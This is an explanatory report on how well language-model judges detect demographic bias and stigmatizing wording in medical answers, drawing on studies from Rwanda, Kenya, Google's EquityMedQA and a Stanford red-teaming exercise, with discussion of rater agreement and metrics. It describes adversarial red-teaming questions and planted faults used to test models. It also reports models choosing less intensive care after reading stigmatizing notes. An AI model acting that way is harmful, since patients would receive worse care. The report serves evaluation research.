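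The Kenyan study shows how much the result depends on who scores and what they read. Using a similar rubric, its family physicians also scored answers for avoiding demographic bias. On average, they gave clinicians' answers 4.86 and the models' answers between 4.91 and 4.94. When two physicians differed by one point, Mwaniki and colleagues kept the lower score, so these averages are, if anything, strict. A judge that gave every Kenyan answer a 5 would have been within 0.2 points of the physicians' averages, and might well have counted as matching them.

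The Rwandan doctors may still have been right. The Kenyan physicians were more experienced and scored different answers, most of them from newer models that had been told to give advice suited to Kenya. Those answers may have contained less bias. The Kenyan physicians may also have missed some bias, and on many criteria they agreed with each other only slightly. Either way, a judge that never reports bias would have failed in Rwanda and probably passed in Kenya, without showing in either country that it could detect bias.

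### Whether the doctors were right

Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a judge could disagree with the doctors because it is closer to the truth. They call comparison with human experts "at best sub-optimal, if not profoundly flawed". Language models had outscored clinicians on the same questions, and medicine often has no agreed definition of a correct answer. Guidelines help, but they leave many cases to clinical judgement, and many poorer countries lack a full set.

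This doubt is more serious for demographic bias than for criteria covered by clinical guidelines. If a judge and a doctor disagree about a malaria drug, a national guideline may settle the disagreement. No guideline lists what Rwandan patients find demeaning, and a local doctor has knowledge of this that a language model may not. However, the panel consisted of only six early-career doctors from one hospital, and it included no patients or community health workers. People often disagree about what counts as bias, so other Rwandans might have marked more or fewer answers as biased.

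The discussions may also have changed the doctors' scores. If one doctor gave an answer a 2 for bias and the other a 5, they had to bring their scores within a point of each other. A doctor who had noticed something offensive could have persuaded a colleague who missed it, or given in. Nobody recorded how the scores changed, so the effect is unknown. The researchers excluded the 18 questions on which the doctors could not agree, and these could have included disputes about bias.

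Williams and colleagues reply that any study of this kind has to choose a human standard. They could have collected independent scores from many doctors for each answer, which would have shown the range of opinion but cost more. They chose a consensus because clinical guidelines also come from structured discussion, and they limit their claims to agreement with that consensus. This is a fair defence of the method, but the results don't show whether two doctors who settled on a 4 agreed from the start or first gave a 2 and a 5.

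### A single untuned prompt

The judges might have done better with other instructions. They had to give eleven scores and one brief justification in a single reply, and bias was the last criterion. The article doesn't mention whether any of the four worked examples had a low score for bias. If all four had a 5, they would have made 5 look like the normal score.

Williams and colleagues kept the prompt simple to see how judges perform without special preparation. They accept that adding Rwandan guidelines, information about local diseases, or examples that explain the scores on subjective criteria might narrow the gap. They also plan to test judges that discuss their scores, as the doctors did. Discussion helps only if at least one judge notices a problem, and virtually none noticed one on the demographic bias criterion.

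The choice is reasonable for a baseline, and many hospitals would probably start with a similar prompt, but it limits the conclusion. The study tested five judges with one prompt, and its discussion generalises from this to the claim that language models "cannot recognise biased output in content presented to them". The same judges may still recognise bias when asked about it more directly.

*Beyond Accuracy*, a study from September 2026, gives some reason to think so. Researchers added irrelevant demographic details to medical questions for six clinical language models. The models' answers changed in 20.3% of the comparisons, and an automated judge reported frequent stereotyping in the material. That judge's task was specifically to find unsupported assumptions about patients, not to rate eleven items with bias last. But frequent reports of stereotyping don't show that the judge was accurate,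 and the texts were not answers to Rwandan health workers.

*The Biased Oracle* (2025) also offers some independent evidence that model judges can miss a difference people notice. People rated the empathy of GPT's explanations of diagnoses and found those for African women less emotionally warm than those for European women. GPT and Claude, acting as judges, gave the two groups scores that did not differ significantly. The human finding is only moderately strong (p = 0.029, with 40 ratings per group). The paper acknowledges that the raters may have felt African women deserved more empathy and so marked their explanations more strictly. The models' emotional warmth scores were also lower for African women, but by a smaller margin, so the judges may have detected a weaker version of the same difference.

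### The age of the judges

All five judges in the Rwandan study date from 2025, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have released stronger models since. As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published a retest of the Rwandan answers with newer judges. Newer models may do better, but greater medical skill alone wouldn't guarantee that. Claude and GPT-5 were among the strongest models available when Williams and colleagues tested them, but they did no better on bias than the small MedGemma.

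A retest would be easy to run. The 524 questions, their answers and the doctors' individual scores are public, and scoring every answer again would cost about $350 at the price of the most expensive judge in the original study. The most informative retest would start with the answers that both doctors scored 1 or 2, the scores that indicate bias on PATH's scale, and check whether a newer judge also gives them low scores.

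## Deciding which answers count as biased

To retest whether a judge detects biased content, a hospital needs answers that people have accurately labelled as biased or sound, with a note of what is wrong with each biased one. The Rwandan scores aren't enough, because they don't show whether a doctor who gave an answer a 4 saw a stereotype or wanted more detail.

### Five kinds of biased content

The table shows five kinds of biased content that a rubric should list, and what a rater needs to know to recognise each.

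| Kind | Example | What the rater has to know |
|---|---|---|
| False race-based physiology | The answer tells a doctor to multiply a Black patient's kidney-function estimate by 1.21 | Current medical evidence |
| Stereotype | The answer assumes that a homeless patient skipped his tablets on purpose | What people say about the group |
| Exclusion or omission of a group | An answer on incontinence covers only women who have given birth | Who else has the condition |
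| Stigmatizing wording | A summary calls the patient a "substance abuser" | How the words affect patients and staff |
| Advice that assumes resources | An answer tells an uninsured patient who is coughing up blood to book a private scan | What the patient can afford and reach |

Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, reports that over 35% of models' answers about alcohol and drug use contained stigmatizing wording. *Detecting stigmatizing language in clinical notes with large language models* cites earlier research which found that the term "substance abuser" led to worse staff attitudes and a lower chance of appropriate treatment than "substance use disorder" did. *Detecting stigmatizing language with large language models* also lists "non-compliant" and "poor historian", a phrase for a patient whose account the doctor doesn't trust, as stigmatizing.

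A list of banned words would not be enough to identify biased answers, because it also matters who is speaking. In interviews for *There's a lot of people who love them*, patients who used drugs wanted respectful language from clinicians but also wanted to be free to call themselves addicts. A summary that quotes a patient calling herself an addict is different from one that calls her an addict.

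Researchers have paid less attention to poverty. *Bias in Large Language Models Across Clinical Applications* (Suenghataiphorn, Tribuddharat and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 38 studies and found that they most often examined race, ethnicity and gender, and that only two examined socioeconomic status. A hospital will probably have to write its own examples of advice that wrongly assumes resources are available. It also has to decide whether such advice counts as bias or as a poor fit with local conditions, which the Rwandan rubric scores separately.

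Some stereotypes cannot be detected in a single answer. *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* cites a study in which GPT-4, asked to describe a case of the inflammatory disease sarcoidosis, made the patient Black 97% of the time. Any one of those descriptions could be reasonable, so raters could not label it as biased.

### EquityMedQA

The largest worked example of this kind of labelling is Google's *A toolbox for surfacing health equity harms and biases* (Pfohl, Cole-Lewis and colleagues, 2024). The researchers built EquityMedQA, seven sets of medical questions designed to draw out biased answers, then collected 17,099 ratings, mostly of answers by Google's medical model Med-PaLM 2.

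| Question set | Size | How the researchers made it |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended adversarial questions | 182 | People wrote them, often with a biased premise |
| Equity in health | 300 | People wrote well-meant questions about US health disparities |
| Manual red teaming | 150 | People targeted faults they had seen in Med-PaLM 2's answers |
| Automated red teaming | 3,558, of which raters used 661 | Med-PaLM 2 wrote variations on earlier questions |
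| Tropical and infectious diseases | 106 | People invented patients in places where each disease is common |
| Manual changed context | 123 pairs | People changed the patient's identity or another detail |
| Automated changed context | 200 pairs | Med-PaLM 2 made the changes |

Raters used three rubrics. For a single answer, they rated the bias as significant, minor or absent, then ticked the kinds of bias they saw. For two answers to the same question, they chose the more biased one or called a tie. The third rubric covered answers to two questions that differed only in the patient's identity or some other detail. Raters first said whether the ideal answers should differ, because details such as the patient's location can change the most likely diagnosis. They then compared the actual answers and said whether the pair showed bias.

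The rubrics list six kinds of bias. Three closely match kinds in the first table: inaccuracy for some groups, exclusion and stereotypes. The others are withholding care or information, ignoring social causes of poor health, and failing to correct a prejudiced question. The last kind matters for labelling because an answer can be polite and medically correct but still leave a slur in the question unchallenged.

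The raters were 11 physicians, 9 health equity experts and 262 members of the American public ("consumers" in the study). Health equity experts study unfair differences in health between groups, and five of the nine also had medical training. All three groups rated the same 238 answers to a mix of ordinary and adversarial questions.

| | Physicians | Equity experts | Consumers |
|---|---|---|---|
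| Ratings that reported bias | 8% | 22% | 43% |
| Answers that a majority called biased | 1.7% | 8.0% | 21.0% |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Chance that a second rater flags an answer the first one flagged | 16% | 31% | 44% |

The last row can be calculated from the others. If raters flag a share p of answers and their alpha is α, the chance that a second rater flags an answer the first has flagged is roughly p + α(1 − p). For consumers this is barely higher than p, so knowing that one consumer had flagged an answer was almost no help in predicting whether another would.

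The majority rates are probably too low. If three consumers each flagged 43% of answers at random, at least two would flag the same answer about 39% of the time, but the reported majority rate is 21%. The likely reason is that Pfohl and colleagues counted minor and significant bias as different verdicts, so an answer with one vote for minor bias, one for significant bias and one for no bias had no majority.

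The physicians' agreement looks much better on another measure, Randolph's kappa, which was 0.74. This measure assumes that raters choosing at random would pick each option equally often. A kappa of 0.74 means that two physicians gave the same verdict on 87% of answers. But two people who each flagged 8% of answers at random would agree on 86%, so the physicians agreed mainly that most answers were fine.

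Pfohl and colleagues calculated agreement among physicians and among experts, but not between the two groups, so comparing the groups depends on how often each reported bias. Across the seven EquityMedQA sets, physicians reported bias in 14.1% of answers and experts in 12.6%, but the difference varied with the type of question. Experts reported more inaccuracy and exclusion in answers about US health disparities, while physicians reported more bias in answers to ordinary questions.

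Consumers differed among themselves even more. Those aged 18 to 24 reported bias in 68% of their ratings, compared with 22% for those aged 65 or over. Black participants reported bias in 59% of their ratings, compared with 37% for white participants.

#### What the raters missed

Physicians' ratings alone are therefore an incomplete standard. A judge that perfectly matched the physicians' majority verdicts would pass most of the answers that a majority of consumers called biased. The consumers were not necessarily right, however. Pfohl and colleagues suggest that consumers may have reported bias out of caution when they lacked the expertise to judge an answer. The rubric also asked only about bias, so raters may have used it to mark down answers that were poor but not biased.

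The experts could miss bias too, so their ratings were not a complete standard. The researchers also used nine questions that Omiye and colleagues had written in 2023 to test for racial myths. According to *Same child, different risk*, four commercial models repeated debunked claims in the 2023 study. Med-PaLM 2 repeated the myth that Black and white patients' skin differs in thickness, and only one of five physicians and one of five equity experts flagged it.

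Most raters also passed answers that recommended kidney calculators that adjust for race, although newer recommended calculators leave race out. One answer multiplied the result by 1.21 for Black patients. That raises an estimate of 50, a sign of reduced kidney function, to 60.5, just above the usual cut-off for normal. As a result, a Black patient could wait longer for treatment.

Tiredness may have contributed, since half the physicians rated at least 344 items and one rated 3,006. The median time per item was just over a minute. Whatever the cause, voting is a poor way to decide whether a claim about physiology is false. A hospital should instead give raters a list of known myths with the current guidance on each, and label any answer that repeats a myth as biased.

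### What disagreement does to a judge's results

Low agreement among raters limits how well any judge can be shown to perform. A judge that behaved exactly like one more physician in the Google study would appear to miss about 84% of the answers flagged by the single physician it was tested against. A judge that never flagged anything would agree with that physician on 92% of answers, more than the 87% on which two physicians agreed.

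Such labels could not be used to confirm that a judge was better, because nobody could tell its correct flags from its mistakes. Agreement would be higher on obvious cases. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) studied 60,896 verdicts from HealthBench's physicians, who disagreed on 22.5% of cases. The physicians agreed on clearly good and clearly bad answers and disagreed on borderline ones, though part of this pattern arises because the study used the same verdicts to define both quality and disagreement.

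The physicians' odds of disagreeing were 2.55 times as high when the question was ambiguous or lacked context, but no higher when the medicine itself was uncertain. Test questions should therefore state where the patient lives and what she can afford. This would remove only a little of the disagreement, since such gaps explained about 3% of the variation.

A hospital could report a judge's results separately for answers on which raters agreed and answers on which they split. He, Shan and colleagues (2026) recommend this in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, after studying judges of software documentation and code. They also warn that judges could appear to outperform the human raters on the items people disputed most, but so could a person whose ratings had not been used to choose those items. The fair comparison is with a human rater whose ratings were also left out of that choice.

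### Choosing raters and combining their labels

Different raters can label different kinds of bias. Clinicians can check claims about physiology against guidance, patients can mark phrases they would find insulting, and community health workers can say whether a family could follow the advice. The Rwandan panel had only doctors. Patients should come from the groups the service treats and include both young and old people, because the Google study found large differences by age.

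Training helps raters apply the same definition but doesn't remove disagreement. The study behind the Wisconsin scorecard, *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025), gave physicians a guide to biased wording and asked them a yes-or-no question about stigmatizing language. They were unanimous on 87% of AI-written summaries but only 61% of the original notes.

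#### How many raters per answer

Suppose 30% of a clinic's patients would object to an answer. If three patients chosen at random rate it, there is a 34% chance (0.7³) that none objects. With ten raters, the chance is 3%. A majority of three raters would call the answer biased only 22% of the time. Counting any single objection as bias catches more of these answers but also wrongly flags more answers, so a hospital should keep the individual votes and report results under both the majority and single-objection rules.

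Studies differ on how best to divide a fixed number of ratings among items. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that comparisons of two models could be more reproducible with fewer items and as many as 100 ratings per item. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rating a set of documents once each gave steadier results than rating half as many twice each. These findings may be compatible, because a second rating adds much less information than dozens do.

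*Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that more raters are needed once the analysis allows for each rater's habits. The best number of raters rose from 9 to 20 in one dataset and from 40 to 100 in another. The three studies suggest that two or three raters are too few for contested wording, though none of them tested labels for a clinical judge. A hospital that can't afford 20 raters for every answer could use three for most answers and a larger panel for a few dozen.

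#### Discussion or a record of the spread

Discussion works well for facts. If one of five raters knows that the claim about skin thickness is a myth, she can show the others the evidence, whereas a majority vote would discard her label. Discussion is riskier for demeaning wording, because a patient who finds a phrase demeaning may give way to four doctors who don't. The hospital should therefore save each rater's independent labels before any discussion. For wording, it can use the share of raters who objected as the label instead of forcing a yes or no.

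Forced choices can also lead a hospital to pick the wrong judge. A rater who finds both "biased" and "not biased" reasonable has to choose one, and people and models may resolve that doubt differently. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) compared five commercial models as judges of toxic online comments. The usual method selected a judge that performed 34% worse than the one they chose after allowing for such doubts. The remedy is to let raters tick every verdict they consider reasonable, which takes little extra effort.

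### Why test sets are enriched

Ordinary outputs contain too few biased examples. In the Google study, equity experts reported bias in 3.0% of answers to ordinary health questions and 12.6% of answers to the EquityMedQA questions. To collect 100 biased answers, a hospital would have to label about 3,300 answers to ordinary questions or 800 to EquityMedQA questions. With two raters per answer, each paid the Rwandan fee of $9.17, the labeling would cost about $61,000 or $15,000, respectively.

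Adversarial questions raise the rate of biased answers by inviting them. A user's wording can be enough to do this. The review *Opportunities and risks of large language models in digital interventions* reports that models use labels such as "addict" more often when the question contains them. *FairMedQA* (2025) argues that just changing "male" to "female" often has too little effect, and therefore uses more elaborate alterations. Having a model write the questions saves work, but Pfohl and colleagues found that their model-written questions generally drew out less bias than human-written ones.

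The other method is to add faults on purpose. The Wisconsin researchers gave models "Anti-Rules", instructions to put errors such as invented facts and omissions into summaries, so that raters would see poor work as well as good. A hospital could do the same with bias by taking a sound answer about a pregnant woman with fever and adding a sentence saying that poor women seldom follow advice. Local raters would still have to confirm that the original answer was sound and that the added sentence was offensive.

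The share of biased answers in an enriched set does not indicate the share in the clinic, and it also affects a judge's precision. If a judge flags 80% of biased answers and 5% of sound ones, 94% of its flags are correct when half the answers are biased, but only about 25% are correct when 2% of the answers are biased.

Sensitivity can also mislead, because planted insults are often blunter than real ones. A judge may catch most of them and still miss a condescending phrase in a genuine letter. A judge may also learn to react to the question instead of the answer, flagging any reply to a question that mentions race. The set needs plenty of sound answers to hostile questions to detect this.

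Adversarial question sets also reflect the models and places they were based on. Pfohl and colleagues based their red-teaming questions on Med-PaLM 2's failures and much of the rest of their set on American health disparities, and they say that work outside Western countries needs its own rubrics and specialised raters. A Rwandan hospital could reuse the method but would need local questions. It should also have the same raters label a random sample of its ordinary outputs, kept separate from the adversarial set, to estimate how common bias is and how many false alarms the judge would raise in daily use.

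## Measuring how much biased content a judge catches

Suppose local raters label 1,000 answers and find 30 of them biased. Judge A passes every answer. Judge B flags 18 of the biased answers, but also 97 of the 970 unbiased ones.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 97% | 89.1% |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.21 |
| Sensitivity | 0% | 60% |
| Specificity | 100% | 90% |
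| Precision | No flags to count | 16% |

Judge A catches no biased content, yet it has higher accuracy and a higher AC1 (the yes-or-no version of the agreement coefficient in the German audit) than the other judge. A hospital that chose its judge by either measure would choose Judge A.

Accuracy counts every correct verdict equally. Judge A is right about the 970 sound answers, so its accuracy is 970/1,000. Judge B is right about 18 biased answers and 873 sound ones, so its accuracy is 891/1,000. Compared with A, B correctly flags 18 more answers and wrongly flags 97 more. A judge can beat A on accuracy only if more than half of its flags are correct. To beat A in this set, even a judge that caught all 30 biased answers would have to flag fewer than 30 of the 970 sound ones.

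Kappa and AC1 differ in how they estimate the agreement expected by chance. The raters call 97% of answers sound and A calls all of them sound, so kappa's expected agreement is 0.03 × 0 + 0.97 × 1 = 0.97. That equals the observed agreement, and kappa is 0. Judge B flags 115 answers, or 11.5%, so its expected agreement is 0.03 × 0.115 + 0.97 × 0.885 = 0.862, and

κ = (0.891 − 0.862) / (1 − 0.862) = 0.21.

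AC1 instead sets the expected agreement at 2π(1 − π), where π is the average of two shares: the share of answers the raters call biased and the share the judge calls biased. For A, π is 0.015 and the expected agreement is only 0.03, so AC1 is (0.97 − 0.03) / (1 − 0.03) = 0.97. For B, π is 0.0725, the expected agreement is 0.134, and AC1 is 0.87. When nearly all answers are sound, AC1 subtracts almost nothing for expected agreement, so A scores high by passing everything. Pakull and colleagues chose Gwet's coefficients because kappa can be misleadingly low when one verdict is rare. That is a good reason to use AC1 for measuring whether two experts are consistent, but AC1 is a poor test of whether a judge finds rare faults.

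Kappa's own drawback is that it changes with the base rate, the share of answers that are biased. If half the answers were biased and judge B still caught 60% of them and flagged 10% of the sound ones, its kappa would be 0.50 instead of 0.21. Its sensitivity and specificity would not change. A hospital needs both of those figures, since a judge that flags every answer has a sensitivity of 100% but a specificity of 0%.

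If the judge gives scores from 1 to 5, the hospital first has to decide which scores will flag an answer. It can start by flagging everything below 5, then lower the cut-off and see how many more biased answers the judge misses for each false alarm avoided. No cut-off helps if the judge gives nearly every answer a 5, as the judges did in the Rwandan study.

### High accuracy where bias is rare or absent

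The judges in *LLMs as Medical Safety Judges* (Diekmann, Fensore and colleagues, 2025) appear to assess bias very well. Four small language models each answered 270 questions from the website of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Five open-weight judges then assessed the 1,080 answers on eight criteria, including a yes-or-no rating of "possibility of bias". Their accuracy on that criterion ranged from 0.92 to 0.98, and the paper lists bias among the criteria on which they agreed best with people.

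An appendix shows that every reference label for bias is "no", so the judges had no biased answers to catch and their sensitivity cannot be calculated. Judge A would have scored 1.00, higher than all five judges. If all the judges' replies were usable, their 2% to 8% shortfall from a perfect score consists entirely of false alarms, or roughly 22 to 86 answers per judge.

Some of those answers may have been biased. Each reference label was the median of three annotators' ratings, so a single "yes" had no effect. The annotators' agreement on bias was also close to chance (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.041). Diekmann and colleagues acknowledge that the "highly skewed" labels limit what their results show about detecting bias.

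The judges handled scientific accuracy better. To check that they weren't simply approving everything, they were tested on 35 plausible answers containing medical errors, all written by ChatGPT. They failed on only one, which claimed that Kyasanur Forest disease, a viral infection, spreads through unpasteurized milk. A similar set of biased answers would have shown whether they could detect bias.

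The German audit has a similar weakness. Most of its judges were over 92% accurate at identifying stigmatizing language in 97 nursing summaries and their source notes, and every judge's agreement coefficient (AC1) on the summaries was above 0.9. Pakull and colleagues describe stigmatizing texts as rare, but they don't report the exact base rate or the judges' sensitivity in their main results. If five of the 97 summaries were stigmatizing, a judge that labeled all 97 as non-stigmatizing would have an accuracy of 95% and an AC1 of 0.95.

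The larger non-reasoning Qwen3 with the baseline instructions was significantly less accurate than the other judges on the original notes. Accuracy doesn't show whether it was the worst at recognising stigma or whether it flagged the most notes and caught the most stigma. The second is possible because the same model caught the most errors in the patient letters while agreeing least with the oncologists.

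### Asking a judge directly about bias

Ansari, Fanous and colleagues (2026), in *Using Large Language Models to Audit Model Healthcare Biases*, had the labels and biased examples needed to measure sensitivity. They used public responses from a Stanford red-teaming exercise, in which 80 clinicians, engineers and medical students wrote 382 prompts to expose faults in GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4 with internet access. Medical reviewers labelled 72 of the 1,146 responses (6.3%) as biased, meaning that the response perpetuated "identity-based discrimination or false stereotypes". GPT-3.5 wrote 30 of the biased responses, GPT-4 wrote 20, and GPT-4 with internet access wrote 22.

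Four judges received each prompt with its response and answered yes or no to whether the response was biased. They answered once immediately and once after writing a critique. The table gives the range of each judge's results across the three sets of responses.

| Judge | Precision | F1 | Sensitivity | Sound responses flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20–32% | 31–43% | 53–65% | 10–13% |
| o1-mini | 26–49% | 30–48% | 34–46% | 3–5% |
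| Llama 3.3 | 12–20% | 18–27% | 34–42% | 11–13% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 13–23% | 16–22% | 22–23% | 6–8% |

The sensitivities follow from F1 and precision. F1 is 2PS/(P + S), where P is precision and S is sensitivity, so S = F1 × P / (2P − F1). On GPT-3.5's responses, for example, GPT-4o had an F1 of 0.432 and a precision of 0.324, which gives a sensitivity of 0.65.

GPT-4o therefore missed between a third and a half of the biased responses, and at least two-thirds of its flags were wrong. It was still far more useful than a judge that never flagged anything, which would have missed every biased response. But as in the invented example, the judge that flagged nothing would have had higher accuracy, scoring 92% on GPT-3.5's responses compared with about 87% for GPT-4o.

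Ansari and colleagues emphasise that o1-mini, which they describe as smaller and cheaper than GPT-4o, beat it on precision by up to 53% in relative terms (36.8% against 24.1%). On the same responses, o1-mini caught only 34% of the biased ones, while GPT-4o caught 53%. They suggest that a smaller model may be preferable where precision or F1 matters most. A hospital whose clinicians have time to check the extra flags should prefer GPT-4o.

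The paper's test of self-criticism has a similar limitation. GPT-4o critiqued responses from GPT-4, and GPT-3.5-turbo critiqued responses from GPT-3.5. The paper reports no significant difference between them (p = 0.597), but the statistical test compared only precision, the share of flags that were correct. GPT-4o's sensitivity after the critique was 51% to 58%, compared with 23% for GPT-3.5-turbo.

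#### One phrase and a very large gain

Ansari and colleagues tried five ways of asking the question:

- Zero Shot, the plain question
- Chain of Thought, which told the judge to think step by step
- Role Prompt, which told it to assume it was a medical professional
- Step Back, which had it rephrase the question in more general terms first
- Thread of Thought, which told it to go through the text "in manageable parts step by step, summarizing and analyzing as we go"

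The last of these gave much better results than the rest. The table's final column is an estimate that assumes the judges' overall sensitivities weight the five styles equally.

| Judge | Thread of Thought: sensitivity | Other four styles: average sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 50% |
| Llama 3.3 | 96% | 24% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 96% | 4% |
| o1-mini | 87% | 28% |

GPT-4o's precision was 87% with Thread of Thought and between 16% and 21% with the other styles, so its gain did not come from flagging more content indiscriminately. Across the judges as a group, false alarms were also slightly less common with Thread of Thought.

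If the Thread of Thought result is right, a hospital could fix most of the problem by adding one sentence to its prompt. But the result needs replication. Thread of Thought differs little from Chain of Thought, with which GPT-4o caught 65%. Physicians in the Google study rarely agreed on which answers were biased, so it is surprising that a judge could match every biased label in the Stanford set. Ansari and colleagues suggest that dividing the text into parts stops the judge from overlooking details. That is plausible, but it doesn't explain why an old model such as GPT-3.5-turbo would go from about 4% to 96%. Any hospital with a labelled test set can check the claim by running the judge on it with and without the added sentence.

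### Stigmatizing language in clinical notes

Stigmatizing language is a narrower target than bias in general, and researchers have tested models on it with many more examples. *Detecting stigmatizing language with large language models* used 3,643 hospital notes, 1,783 of them labelled stigmatizing by people. Two small Llama models, with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters, had to answer "S" for stigmatizing or "N" for not, with one letter per note.

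Accuracy was informative because the set was almost balanced. A judge that always answered N would have been right 51.1% of the time. The 3-billion-parameter model scored as low as 51.9%, when it found 35 of the 1,783 stigmatizing notes.

The researchers also tested a prompt with six labelled examples, three of each kind. The table shows the results at the lowest of three randomness settings.

| Model | Examples in the prompt | Stigmatizing notes caught | Sound notes flagged |
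|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | None | 2.0% | 0.3% |
| 3 billion parameters | Six | 28.9% | 5.8% |
| 8 billion parameters | None | 15.2% | 1.7% |
| 8 billion parameters | Six | 94.1% | 52.6% |

Without examples, both models flagged almost none of the notes. With examples, the larger model caught almost all the stigmatizing notes but also flagged more than half of the sound ones. At those rates, in a hospital with 10,000 outputs a month, 2% of them biased, it would catch 188 of the 200 biased outputs and wrongly flag more than 5,000 others. Half the examples were stigmatizing, which may have led the model to treat stigma as equally common in the notes it judged. Many of the false alarms came from long notes, where the model misclassified neutral descriptions of serious illness as judgment of the patient.

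The paper reports that accuracy varied by type of note, from 69.4% for emergency department notes to 55.8% for nursing and other care plans. The difference arises because only a third of the emergency notes were stigmatizing, compared with 60% of the care plans, and models that usually answer N are right more often when fewer notes are stigmatizing. Averaged over all the settings, the models caught similar shares of the stigmatizing notes, 39% for emergency notes and 35% for care plans, and they were slightly better at passing care plans that weren't stigmatizing.

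Further training seems to help a model more than a few examples in the prompt do. *Detecting stigmatizing language in clinical notes with large language models* trained another Llama model with 8 billion parameters on labelled intensive care notes, with a focus on patients who use drugs. The model was 97.2% accurate, and 97.9% accurate on notes from a different health system. Prompting with examples was the second most accurate method. Both methods also found stigmatizing notes that the human annotators had missed. How many stigmatizing notes a model misses at that accuracy depends on how common they are. The training also required more than 77,000 labelled notes, and few hospitals could produce that many for the kinds of bias that matter locally.

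#### Models that stigmatizing language can sway

A judge that overlooks stigmatizing language may still respond to it. In *Artificial Intolerance*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave nine recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, notes about patients with sickle cell disease, obesity, cirrhosis or fibromyalgia. Each note had a neutral version and versions with up to 21 stigmatizing phrases, all with the same vital signs and test results. For example, a neutral note said that a man with sickle cell disease "still has 10/10 pain", while a stigmatizing version said he "is insisting that his pain is 'still a 10.'"

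The models then chose among four treatment options, scored from 0 for the most dismissive to 100 for the most comprehensive. All nine models tended to choose less intensive care after reading stigmatizing notes. A single stigmatizing phrase shifted their choices, and more phrases shifted them further. The wording had a much larger effect than changing the patient's age, race or gender.

Huang and colleagues then tried two remedies, each on the model most affected for that condition. Letting the model reason for longer reduced the effect but did not remove it. Having the model first rewrite the note in neutral language, with definitions of the three kinds of stigma to remove, worked less well. They infer from this that models "struggle to explicitly identify" stigmatizing language but are still influenced by it.

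The first half of that inference is weaker than the second because the study has no detection rate, as it never asked the models to point out the stigmatizing phrases. A model could also recognise a phrase as stigmatizing but be unable to undo the harm. The neutral sickle cell note explains that the patient had trouble getting to an appointment because he had moved and had to push his wheelchair three blocks from the bus stop. The stigmatizing note says that he "no-showed". The rewriting instructions forbade adding anything to the original, so even a model that recognised the problem with that phrase could write only that he had missed the appointment.

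The effect on decisions is well supported, however, and could matter for judging. If a summary describes a patient as exaggerating his pain, a judge that responds like these models may also rate weak pain relief as appropriate. The judge would then miss the bias and also give distorted scores for medical quality. Nobody appears to have tested this with clinical judges, but a hospital could do so by having its judge score the same treatment advice after a neutral note and after a stigmatizing one.

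### Why judges miss biased content

The judges in the Stanford study were older and mostly weaker than those in the Rwandan study, yet they reported bias, while the newer judges reported hardly any. The two studies differed in many ways.

| | Ansari and colleagues | Diekmann and colleagues | Williams and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question about bias | Is the response biased, yes or no? | Possibility of bias, yes or no | How far does the answer avoid bias, from 1 to 5? |
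| Other criteria in the same reply | None | Seven | Ten |
| Texts | Responses to prompts written to expose faults | Answers to a US health agency's questions | Answers to Rwandan health workers' questions |
| Reference labels | 6.3% biased | None biased | Some answers marked down |
| Share in which judges reported bias | About 5% to 16% | Up to about 8% | Almost none |

One possible cause is that a broad criterion gets little attention when the judge has to score many others in the same reply. Li and colleagues' review of 134 healthcare studies suggests that judges often imitate scoring by relying on cues in the text instead of applying a rubric as a set of rules. A polite medical answer contains few cues that would suggest a low score for bias. But the judges in Diekmann and colleagues' study also gave all their verdicts in one reply and still reported bias in some answers, so a long rubric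 alone doesn't stop a judge from reporting it. The five-point scale may matter more, because a judge can treat a 5 as the normal score for an unremarkable answer, whereas a yes-or-no question requires it to decide whether a fault is present. No study has tested the same judge on the same answers with both formats, so this explanation is untested.

There is better evidence that models have a default verdict. The small Llama models passed nearly every note without examples and flagged far more with them. The test was controlled, since the notes and models stayed the same, but it used weak models and covered only stigmatizing language in American notes. The Rwandan judges were not all lenient in general, but they could still have had a default verdict for bias alone. Williams and colleagues did not vary their worked examples, so their study cannot show whether examples of biased answers would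 have changed the judges' verdicts on bias.

Li, Akhtar and colleagues favour the explanation that the judge shares the writing model's gaps in knowledge. Their review did not test this, and two findings suggest that it is not the whole explanation. In Rwanda, the judges also gave full marks to answers that people had written. In the Stanford study, OpenAI's models wrote every response, but OpenAI's GPT-4o caught more of the bias than Meta's Llama 3.3. GPT-4o may be the better model, so the comparison doesn't rule out shared gaps. A proper test would have judges from several companies each grade responses from all of those companies' models, along with biased text written by people.

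A lack of local knowledge could explain some of the Rwandan misses, but not why GPT-4o missed a third or more of the biased responses in a set that American clinicians and engineers had helped create. Nobody has tested this explanation directly in Rwanda. Researchers could ask doctors from other countries to score the same answers. If those doctors also gave full marks where the Rwandan doctors did not, a lack of local knowledge would be a likely cause. Researchers could also add notes on local stereotypes to the judge's prompt and check whether it then flagged the biased answers, not just more answers overall.

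These causes call for different remedies. A separate yes-or-no question is easy to add and would help if the rubric is the cause. Examples would help if the judge is giving a default verdict, though they may produce many false alarms. If the judge lacks the knowledge, neither remedy is likely to work, and the hospital would need to supply it or rely on local readers.

### How many biased examples a test needs

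A judge that catches all 20 biased answers in a test could still miss many others. If its true miss rate is m, the probability that it catches all 20 is (1 − m)²⁰, which is about 0.05 when m is 14%. The test therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, only miss rates above about 14%. If a hospital's outputs included 200 biased answers a month, the judge could still miss about 28 of them.

If a judge misses none of n biased examples, the upper 95% confidence limit on its miss rate is roughly 3/n. The table gives the exact number of examples needed for a given limit, and the larger number needed if the judge misses one.

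| Miss rate the test must rule out | Biased examples, none missed | Biased examples, one missed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% or more | 29 | 46 |
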